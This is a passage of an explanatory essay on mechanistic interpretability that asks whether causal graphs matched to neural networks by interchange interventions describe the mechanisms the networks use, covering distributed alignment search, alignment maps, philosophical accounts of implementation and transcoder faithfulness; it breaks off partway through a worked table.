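# Do Causal Graphs Found by Intervention Describe the Mechanisms a Model Uses?

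## How interventions are used to match a network to a causal graph

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network to explain how it turns an input into an output. Researchers often write such an explanation as a causal graph, which is a small set of variables, each with a stated rule for computing it from others. A graph for adding two-digit numbers, for example, might have one variable for the sum of the last digits and another for whether to carry a one. To test the graph, researchers change the network's internal state partway through a run and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. If it does so nearly every time, many researchers conclude that the network works the way the graph describes, though others doubt that this follows.

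A network's internal state consists of its activations. Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers are the layer's activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own running list, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can already account for everything a network does in terms of its weights and activations, and can measure and change those activations more precisely than anyone can with a brain or an economy. But the raw numbers don't give an explanation that a person can follow.

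### Why reading the activations is not enough

An older way to look for such an account is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many properties found in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They also urge care in drawing conclusions from such findings, because a property can be present in the activations without any later layer using it.

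In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a layer of a language model. The neuron holds −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input.

Real networks show milder versions of this. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the chance rate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its parent category could often be read from one model, Qwen3 14B, but the directions that carried it had only a weak effect on the model's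 word predictions.

The shape of a model's representations can also mislead researchers about how the model uses them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding six and eight to get 14, in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, and later converting 14 to February. It does this even though language models represent the months of the year in a circle. Part of the evidence came from copying internal state from month questions into plain addition problems. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. A probe for circles could not have shown how the model computes the answer, because researchers have to change the information in a network and observe the effect to find out how the network uses it.

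### Causal graphs and interchange interventions

A causal graph consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a mechanism for each that computes its value from the values of its parents. An intervention overrides one of these mechanisms with a fixed value. Variables upstream keep their values, and variables downstream are recomputed using the fixed value.

The standard practice example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the right answer is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious graph has two intermediate variables, Y1 and Y2. Y1 is True when x1 = x2, Y2 is True when x3 = x4, and the output is True when Y1 and Y2 are equal.

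An interchange intervention takes two inputs. The base input is the one that researchers run and observe. The source input supplies a value, which they copy into the base run. Here is one such swap, on Y2, with shapes as the objects:

| Run | Objects | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
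| Base, with Y2 copied from the source | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | True | True |

Both inputs give False when run normally, but the graph predicts True after the swap, so a network cannot pass this test by repeating the answer from either run.

To do the same inside a network, we need to know which activations represent Y2. Geiger and colleagues made this easy by building a small network by hand to follow the graph. It represents each object by two numbers: the triangle is (0.682, 0.333) and the square is (−0.812, 0.456). The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four respond to differences between the first two objects, and the other four to differences between the last two.

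On the base input, the two pentagons cancel out, so the first four neurons are at zero. The triangle and the square differ by 1.494 in one number and by 0.123 in the other, so the second four neurons hold those two values and two zeros. On the source input, the last two objects are both triangles, so the second four neurons are all at zero. When those four zeros are copied into the base run, the later layers receive eight zeros, just as they would if both pairs had matched. The network outputs True, as the graph predicts. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and so 6,561 pairings of a base with a source. The network's output matches the graph's for all of them, and also when Y1 and Y2 come from two different sources.

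Ordinary testing could not have shown this much. A rival graph whose only intermediate variable is a copy of x1, with all the comparing left to the final step, also gets every answer right, so it differs from the original graph only under intervention. Suppose we keep the same base and use a source that begins with two squares. Y1 is True in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and the original graph still predicts False. Copying x1 replaces the base's first pentagon with a square, so neither pair matches, and the rival graph predicts True.

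Trained networks rarely match a graph perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the graph predicts. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. On a balanced True-or-False task, guessing scores 50%.

### Alignment maps

In the hand-built network, Y1 and Y2 have separate groups of neurons because its designers built it that way. Training doesn't guarantee this separation, and one neuron often helps represent several things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with two hidden neurons to show how this overlap can make a test unreliable.

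The network computes whether two inputs, p and q, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first layer rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, and it outputs True when the two hidden neurons add up to more than 1.8. In the base run, p = 0 and q = 1, and the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. In the source run, p = 1 and q = 1, and the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. According to the graph, copying p from the source run into the base run makes both inputs true, so the output should be True. Copying the first neuron across leaves the base run with 0.60 and 0.94, a total of 1.54. This is below 1.8, so the network outputs False, and the match between p and the first neuron fails.

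Suppose the researchers instead undo the rotation before they swap, so that the two coordinates are p and q. They copy p from the source and rotate again, and the neurons then hold 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, so the output is True. The graph does fit this network. The first test failed because it swapped a neuron's value, which is a mix of p and q, instead of p alone.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations so that researchers can pair parts of them with variables of the graph. The term comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Write b for the layer's activations on the base input, s for its activations on the source input and φ for the map. Let D be a filter that keeps the coordinates paired with the chosen variable and sets the rest to zero. The intervention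 replaces b with

φ⁻¹( (1 − D) φ(b) + D φ(s) )

The intervention transforms both sets of activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source s and the others from the base b, and transforms the result back. The network then finishes its run from the altered state. When the map is a rotation, the new state can be written in a shorter form, used by Feucht and colleagues, as b + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀb), where the columns of the matrix R are the k chosen directions. Only the part of the activations that lies along those directions changes.

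Researchers have to decide how flexible the map can be. The strictest option is to use no map and swap the activations of individual neurons directly. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tried this in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a network of 20 neurons to produce as many response tokens as there were tokens at the start of the sequence, a task that requires some kind of counting. Two of the neurons visibly rose and fell with the count, but swapping them gave an IIA of only 39.9%, and the errors followed no consistent pattern.

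A rotation allows a variable to lie along any direction, spread over many neurons, while preserving all lengths and angles. Using rotations fits with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode each piece of information in a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). A general invertible linear map can also stretch and skew, so two variables no longer need to occupy perpendicular directions in the network. On a variant of the counting task, Grant and colleagues got fairly low scores with rotations and above 95% with linear maps. They concluded that one could use a linear map to recover distinct variables for the count and the phase of the task from the network's activations, and control its behaviour with them, but not that the network itself had such variables.

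Nonlinear maps can also capture information that lies along curves. Sutter and colleagues build theirs from reversible residual networks, which are neural networks whose inputs can be computed exactly from their outputs. Adding or widening layers makes the map more powerful, and a powerful enough map can produce high scores even on untrained networks.

### Distributed alignment search

A person can work out the rotation on paper for two neurons, but finding it for hundreds or thousands requires a search. Before 2023, researchers mostly tried groups of neurons one after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues in a 2023 paper, finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains neural networks.

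1. Choose a variable of the graph, a place in the network such as one layer at one token, and the number k of coordinates to pair with the variable. These choices take trial and error. *PLOT* (2026) notes that finding the right place can mean fitting alignments at many sites, and according to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), standard DAS needs a manual search over k.
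2. Sample pairs of base and source inputs. For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues made 640,000 examples for training and 19,200 for testing.
3. Compute the graph's counterfactual output for each pair: run the source through the graph, copy the variable's value into the base run and record the answer. This step involves only the graph.
4. Train the map. Run the network on the base input with the intervention in place, measure how far its output is from the graph's answer, and adjust the map to shrink the gap. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Since only the chosen directions matter, the implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns just those k vectors instead of the full rotation.
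5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The 2023 paper was less strict about the last step. Its main hierarchical equality results are the best of three runs, scored on the training pairs. These scores are probably only a little too high, because a rotation of just 16 or 32 neurons has little capacity to memorise 640,000 pairs. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a held-out test set and saw a similar pattern for rotations.

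The network had three layers and solved the task perfectly. In its first layer, with 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the graph with both Y1 and Y2. The best score from a search over groups of neurons was 60%, and the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The graph that only stores x1 stayed near chance in every layer. A graph with Y1 alone scored between 85% and 99% in the first layer, as expected, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. By the third layer, all three graphs scored about 50%.

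Because DAS trains a rotation to raise IIA, it might produce a high IIA even on a network that has not learned the task. To check this, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than a coin toss. Training the rotation did not raise IIA in small networks. IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. The check therefore supports the results for the small trained networks but gives a reason for some caution with very wide ones.

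DAS is still widely used, now on much larger models. For the question about months, Feucht and colleagues trained it to find the input month in Llama-3.1-8B. In a successful swap, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" makes the model answer December. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, this worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the block, the score for the month fell by about 80 points, while the score for swapping the answer reached 100%. The researchers inferred that the model combines the month and offset in that block. They had to compare scores across places and variables to infer this, because a single high IIA would not have been enough evidence.

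### What a high score leaves open

The 2023 paper also reports a perfect score that was misleading. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. The graph had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". In one of the later layers, DAS found a subspace for this variable with an IIA of 100%. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it into the identities of the two words with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore held the two words, which the model presumably had not yet compared. The same test on hierarchical equality scored at chance, which suggests that the network had stored the relation itself in that case.

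The graph needs more than a high IIA to be the mechanism the network uses. At the least, it seems, the network should compute the variable at that place in ordinary runs, when nobody intervenes, and the later layers should read the variable from there. One might also want the match to hold on inputs outside the test, not to depend on internal states that the network never reaches by itself, and to fail for graphs that describe a different computation. Researchers disagree on how much of this to require, and their answers fall into three broad views.

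There are three views of what a match between a network and a graph shows. The first, which Geiger and colleagues have developed most fully, defines implementing a graph as agreeing with it under the paired interventions, so IIA measures how close a network comes to implementing it. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, argues for the second view, that a graph of a real mechanism must pass this test but a wrong graph can also pass, because an intervention can produce the right outputs by linking parts of the network that are unrelated in ordinary runs. The third view, which Sutter and colleagues reached a year earlier, is that a match shows little unless researchers assume something about how networks encode information, because a flexible enough map can match almost any network to almost any graph.

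## The view that matching a graph under intervention is implementing it

On the first view, a network implements a graph when the two agree under all the paired interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the philosophical case for this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They begin by asking what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation, a question much older than deep learning.

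### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's answer

The simplest account of implementation is that a system carries out a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that its state changes match the computation's steps. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, if this were right, every ordinary object would carry out every computation of a certain kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through his argument step by step.

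Radiation from outside keeps disturbing a rock, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can therefore divide the seven minutes into seven distinct stages, s1 to s7. An automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. If an automaton alternates between states A and B, we can define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. John Searle made a similar claim that, by this reasoning, the wall behind him runs the word processor Wordstar. Shagrir notes that such claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

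Chalmers objects that Putnam's map copies only one history of the automaton. An automaton's rules also cover steps that it doesn't take on a given run. If the rules say that D follows C, then a system that implements them would have to go to D if it were in C, even if it never enters C. The rock went from A to B on this occasion, but in slightly different surroundings it might have done something else. Chalmers doesn't rest his objection on "s1, s3, s5 or s7" being an unnatural state, because he doubts that anyone can draw the line between natural and unnatural states objectively.

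Chalmers goes on to show that meeting this demand for counterfactuals (facts about what would have happened) is not enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably steps through a fixed sequence, and a dial, a part that stays at any setting we choose. Each dial setting gives a separate, reliable history. We can match each history to the steps the automaton would take from a different starting state, until we have covered all its states. Every conditional of the form "if it were in this state, it would go to that one" is then true of the rock, though we would not say the rock is computing anything.

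The problem arises because the automaton's state is a single label with no parts, so a map can group physical states arbitrarily. Chalmers's remedy was an automaton whose state is a list of separate components. A system implements it only if the system has corresponding parts that affect one another as the components do. A causal graph imposes the same kind of requirement. For hierarchical equality, the network needs one part for Y1 and another for Y2, and changing either must affect the output as the graph specifies.

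Some philosophers still object to the whole approach, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. At least for neural networks, though, researchers can test what a network would do in some internal state by putting it in that state and running it.

### What "really uses" could add

Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, though a few philosophers deny that it is one. They follow James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account of causal explanation, on which explaining an event means finding the factors that made a difference to it. We can then say what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, how to control the outcome.

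In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is a poor explanation, since it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. "It pecked because the target was red" is better, despite containing less detail, because it correctly implies what would have happened with other colours.

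Suppose that a network has passed every swap for the hierarchical equality graph, and a sceptic says that it doesn't really use Y2. A supporter of the view can ask what would be different if it did. If the sceptic can name an intervention after which the network and the graph would behave differently, the match was incomplete. If not, the graph can be used to answer every question of the form "what if this variable had been different?", and on Woodward's account those are the questions an explanation has to answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to imagine what more anyone could ask of a causal explanation of a single, precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time.

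They also connect this to what philosophers mean by representation. On the criteria they adopt, part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the part could misrepresent the property. "Use" here means that changing the part changes what the system does, which is a stricter standard than a probe meets. The variable Y2 meets all three criteria. Its value tracks whether the last two objects match, the output depends on it, and an intervention can set it to False when the objects do match, which makes the output wrong. They suggest that the neurons paired with Y2 inherit its meaning because those neurons play the same causal role.

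The argument's weak point is the word "every". To match, the graph only has to give correct predictions about its own variables, and only under interventions that the researcher has agreed to count. The researcher has to specify these interventions in the definition of a match.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

The central equation is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, the graph. L_i is the network under an intervention i, and Run(L_i) is the full list of values its variables then take, from the inputs through the hidden neurons to the output. The function τ (tau) translates this list into values for the graph's variables, and ω (omega) translates the intervention on the network into an intervention on the graph.

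On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the graph and run the graph. If the two sides are equal for every intervention that ω covers, (τ, ω) is an exact transformation. The function ω can leave out some interventions on the network, since some, such as overwriting half of the neurons that encode Y2, may correspond to nothing in the graph. But τ and ω together have to reach every setting of the graph's variables and every intervention on it, so each variable in the graph must have a counterpart in the network.

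A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation whose translations come from sorting neurons into groups. For each graph variable X, we choose a group of neurons, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that reads the value of X from that group. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. These choices determine τ, which applies each π_X to its group, and ω, which turns an intervention that sets whole groups of neurons into one that sets the matching variables.

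*Causal Abstraction* proves that any such sorting amounts to dropping the neurons that belong to no group, merging each group into a single variable, and merging values that the graph treats as the same, as when we count crimson and scarlet as red.

Researchers usually define π_X for an intermediate variable by running each input through both models and labelling the resulting state of X's group of neurons with the value that X takes in the graph. If two inputs leave the group in exactly the same state but the graph gives X a different value for each, the graph is not an abstraction of the network under that grouping. The labelling also leaves π_X undefined for states that no input produces, so the definition places no constraint on what the network would do in those states.

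### A network that fits exactly

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network for hierarchical equality that is small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which is 0 or 1. Every later neuron applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The four neurons of the first hidden layer compute

ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4), ReLU(x4 − x3)

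At most one of the first two can be above zero, and their sum is the distance between x1 and x2, which we can call a. The other two add up to the distance between x3 and x4, which we can call b. From these sums, the second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron combines them with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

An output of zero means True and anything above zero means False.

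| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | False |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | False |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | True |

To match the network to the graph, we pair Y1 with the first two neurons of the first hidden layer and Y2 with the other two. Each variable is True when its two neurons have equal values, which happens only when both are zero. We don't pair the second hidden layer with any variable.

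Suppose the base input is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the source input is 0, 1, 1, 1. Exactly one pair matches in each, so both runs give False. The first hidden layer holds 0, 0, 1, 0 in the base run and 0, 1, 0, 0 in the source run. Copying Y1 from the source run into the base run means copying the first two neurons, so the base run's layer becomes 0, 1, 1, 0. Now a and b are both 1, the sum is −1.98, and the network outputs True. The graph also gives True, because Y1 and Y2 are now both False.

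The four rows of the table cover every case, because the later layers receive the first hidden layer only through a and b, and a swap can only set each of these to 0 or 1. The match is therefore exact. A source that begins 1, 0 would have put 1, 0 in the first two neurons instead of 0, 1, but neither the graph nor the rest of the network depends on which of the two objects is larger.

The subtracted terms don't change the answers in the table, but they help with other inputs. If the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 2, then |a − b| alone would be 1 and the network would wrongly output False, but subtracting 2.97 brings the output to zero. The subtraction fails for some inputs, where one difference is far larger than the other.

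On this view, the network literally makes two comparisons and then compares the results. The pattern of effects under intervention is enough, so nobody has to find a neuron that represents equality.

### Partial matches

For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version of the equation. Researchers choose how to score the similarity between the network's translated values and the graph's, which interventions to sample and how often, and which statistic, such as the average, to combine the scores with. IIA is the special case that scores each swap as right or wrong and averages the scores.

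They give an example with addition. The detailed model adds two whole numbers exactly. The simpler model uses only multiples of ten, so it computes 27 + 15 as 20 + 10. If we round the true sum down to a multiple of ten, the two models differ by ten when the last digits add up to ten or more, and otherwise they agree. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5, while the worst-case error is 10. Which of these better measures how well the simpler model describes the detailed one depends on what someone wants to use the simpler model for.

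This is what Geiger and colleagues mean by graded faithfulness. They note that, for safety reasons, we might need a perfectly faithful account of a network on some kinds of input and care less about others. An average IIA doesn't show whether the failures fall on the inputs that matter. IIA also compares only the final outputs, but the equation holds only if every variable in the graph agrees. In a graph with several steps, a later variable could take the wrong value after a swap without changing the answer.

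A partial match also raises a problem for the view. If a network agrees with the graph in 95% of swaps, then strictly it implements a messier graph that includes the exceptions. Yet we would often prefer to say that it runs the simple graph and sometimes makes mistakes. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this can be reasonable, because the simpler graph may predict new cases better, or may describe an ideal that the system's own error correction moves it towards. But if so, people are choosing between graphs partly on grounds other than how closely they match the network.

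### Translations, and a variable that does nothing

The small ReLU network keeps its two comparisons in separate neurons. For trained networks, supporters of the view allow researchers to re-describe the network with an alignment map and then look for a constructive abstraction of the result. Geiger and colleagues call this abstraction-under-translation. They propose that a system implements a computation only if the computation's graph is an abstraction of the system under some translation.

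Without limits on the translation, the minimum is easy to meet, and they give an awkward example themselves. Their circuit for hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 is True when the first pair of objects matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Nothing else in the circuit depends on D1, so it has no effect on ordinary inputs.

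The circuit still matches the graph with Y1 and Y2. The translation takes D1 as Y1 and counts Y2 as True when D1 and D2 are equal. This gives Y2 the right value on ordinary inputs, because the final answer is True exactly when the second pair matches if the first pair matches, and exactly when the second pair doesn't match if the first pair doesn't.

Suppose the first pair in a base input matches and the second doesn't. D1 is then True and D2 is False, so Y1 is True and Y2 is False. We copy Y1 = False from a source and keep Y2 = False. Keeping Y2 False requires D1 and D2 to differ, so to write this back into the circuit, the translation has to set D1 to False and D2 to True. The circuit outputs True, as the graph predicts, but only because the intervention rewrote D2, which holds the final answer, and D1 still has no effect on the output.

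Geiger and colleagues accept that many people will say this circuit doesn't really implement the graph. They keep the definition anyway and attribute this reluctance to a sense of what makes a good explanation. On their account, the circuit does implement the graph in a minimal sense, but knowing this may not be very useful.

That seems to me the most important concession in their case. It saves the definition, but it means that even defenders of the view must accept that a perfect match doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Anyone who runs these tests to learn how a network works will want a good explanation.

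### What supporters require of a map

Implementation alone requires only that the map be invertible and that the interventions it gives access to be modular. Interventions are modular if researchers can change one variable while leaving the others as they were, if interventions on two different variables give the same result in either order, and if a second intervention on the same variable replaces the first. A rotation meets these conditions, and so does the translation in the circuit with D1 and D2. Sutter and colleagues have proved that, under mild assumptions, some such map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence for their minimal notion of implementation.

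Supporters don't insist on linear maps either. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues say that the linear representation hypothesis may be too restrictive, and that a general theory shouldn't rule out other structures in advance. They cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. Several symbols can share the same line at different magnitudes, so no rotation separates them. When they wrote their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores nonlinearly.

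They ask for more when the aim is a good explanation. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, but they usually want to know how it will behave on new inputs or after further training. Most tasks are also vaguely defined. Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned to compare two comparisons, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. If the child fails, we would conclude that the variable we found stood for "same expression" at best, not for sameness in general.

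A graph can support predictions like this only if the system's own processing carries new inputs to the same internal variables. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the map doesn't fit the way the system works. For instance, nothing in the circuit with D1 and D2 keeps track of Y2. They suggest that this gives some reason to prefer linear maps, since linearly readable information is probably easy for later layers to read. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in Turkish lira. But Geiger and colleagues propose no general rule, and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

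### Base-10 addition in Llama

The study of Llama-3.1-8B and the months of the year shows the view at its best. Geiger is one of the study's senior authors, and its maps are all linear. Feucht and colleagues asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and also gave it plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model got 82% of the month questions right, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

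The natural alternative to addition was a graph in which the model moves directly around its circle of months. The researchers trained DAS separately for each task, at the last token of the question and after every attention and feed-forward block, to find three variables: the starting month (or day, or hour), the offset and the answer. For weekdays and hours, as for months, the scores suggested that the model combines its inputs in the feed-forward block of layer 18. The offset reached that token around layer 15. Plain addition was broadly similar, but its inputs were harder to separate there, with an IIA of only about 60%.

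This located the step but didn't show whether it was addition. To test that, the researchers copied activations between tasks. If the model works with the number 14, then activations from "6+8=" should make it answer February to a month question. These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks, and on the months task they gave it about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

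Swaps in the other direction, which copied activations from month questions into plain sums, gave even stronger evidence. Three and fifteen both correspond to March, so a model that moved around a circle of months would have no reason to keep them apart, but after these swaps the model gave different numbers for the two. The researchers also copied activations from questions the model gets wrong, such as "what is twenty months after October?". In 63% of these swaps the model produced the correct sum, here 30, which suggests that it had added correctly and then failed to turn the result into a month. Consistent with this, a probe couldn't reliably find the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

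Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. They found 28 in the layer 18 block, about 0.2% of its neurons. These neurons respond to sums in repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For example, one neuron with period 10 responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the remaining neurons in the block to zero cut it only to 86%.

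The researchers conclude that the model has a general addition mechanism, which it reuses for months, weekdays and hours. I find this convincing as an account of layer 18, mainly because the graph predicted what would happen when they moved activations between tasks that DAS had handled separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard say a good explanation should generalise in this way, but their definition of implementation doesn't require it, and the evidence from the 28 neurons isn't an interchange match.

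The account has gaps. Swaps between tasks worked much less reliably than swaps within a task. To steer the model by changing only the repeating number patterns, the researchers had to make the patterns ten times stronger than normal, which they took as a sign that the patterns alone may not fully control what happens later. They didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, or whether it subtracts in the same way when asked for the month four months before July.

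## The view that a graph can match exactly and still misstate the mechanism

Feucht and colleagues supported their account of addition with more evidence than the definition of implementation requires. People who hold the second view think researchers need such extra evidence even when a graph matches perfectly. They regard a mechanism as how a network produces its output, and agreement under the interventions that researchers chose to allow may not establish that. The problem can arise in a network with only five variables.

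### Same results, different methods

Two procedures are extensionally equivalent if they give the same results. A description of a procedure is intensionally correct if it also correctly describes how the procedure reaches those results. The interpretability researcher Georg Lange gives the example of two models that have both learned to multiply perfectly. One might compute x times y by adding up y copies of x, while the other uses the method taught in school. They agree on every pair of numbers, so a correct description of one could predict all the answers of the other and still be wrong about how it works.

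Supporters of the first view also want more than matching answers. Geiger and colleagues don't count recursive functions, a mathematical way of specifying what can be computed, as computational models, because they capture computable functions only as mappings from inputs to outputs. Interventions are meant to show how the output is computed. If a model multiplies by repeated addition, it keeps a running total, and changing that total halfway through should change the answer by the same amount.

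But an intervention test also compares results. It compares more of them, because it includes what the network does on each input when a variable is set to a particular value. Two mechanisms can still agree on every result if the test leaves out the interventions that would distinguish them.

### What faithfulness means

Researchers who make the stronger demand usually ask for a faithful explanation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation accurately represents a model's true reasoning process, so matching the model's behaviour is not enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal mechanisms.

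Other researchers use "faithfulness" in a weaker sense. In work on circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour, it often means how well the circuit reproduces the full model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examine ways of measuring this by ablating the rest of the model. The post *how far can observation take us* calls a circuit observationally faithful if it gives the same output as the full model on every input in some domain, and considers whether that is enough to identify the right explanation. A circuit could score perfectly on either measure and still be unfaithful in the stronger sense.

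The stronger sense is harder to measure because nobody has a separate record of a large model's true reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers can make the comparison in toy models, where they know the mechanism in advance.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, examines this possibility with a transcoder. A transcoder substitutes for one layer of a network by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. The layer in the note takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number can do this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features.

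Olah then made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. This time the transcoder learned a feature that responds to this input as a whole and outputs all three ones together. Training rewards this because one active feature replaces three. The original layer processes this input the same way as any other.

Both methods give the right output for the repeated input, but they differ if we lower its first number to 0.9. In the original layer, only the first output falls. The memorised feature responds to the sum of the first three numbers, so its contribution to all three outputs falls. Olah measured this difference with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the memorised feature disappeared, though some of the other features were still slightly wrong.

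A replacement can also have the wrong number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers. In a toy model built from true-or-false logic, these transcoders could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. Lange points out that a one-layer replacement can reproduce a two-step circuit's output on every input without being faithful to the circuit.

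Transcoders learn from layer outputs, so one might expect a graph that has also passed interventions on its intermediate variable to be free of this kind of error.

### A puzzle with two inputs

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a graph that passes such interventions but identifies the wrong cause. Its example is a network with two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3. No other node uses X4, so the output depends only on X1. The post then restricts the inputs to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so that X1 and X2 are always equal.

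The graph is a chain of three variables. Y2 copies Y1, and the output Y3 copies Y2. If we pair Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, the graph describes the network correctly. The author pairs Y1 with X2 instead and leaves the other two pairings alone. To set Y2 to some value, we set X3 to that value. The test covers each input without intervention and with Y2 set to 0 or 1:

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Network (X1, X2, X3, X4, X5) | Paired values (X2, X3, X5) | Graph (Y1, Y2, Y3) |
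|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Y2 = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Y2 = 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
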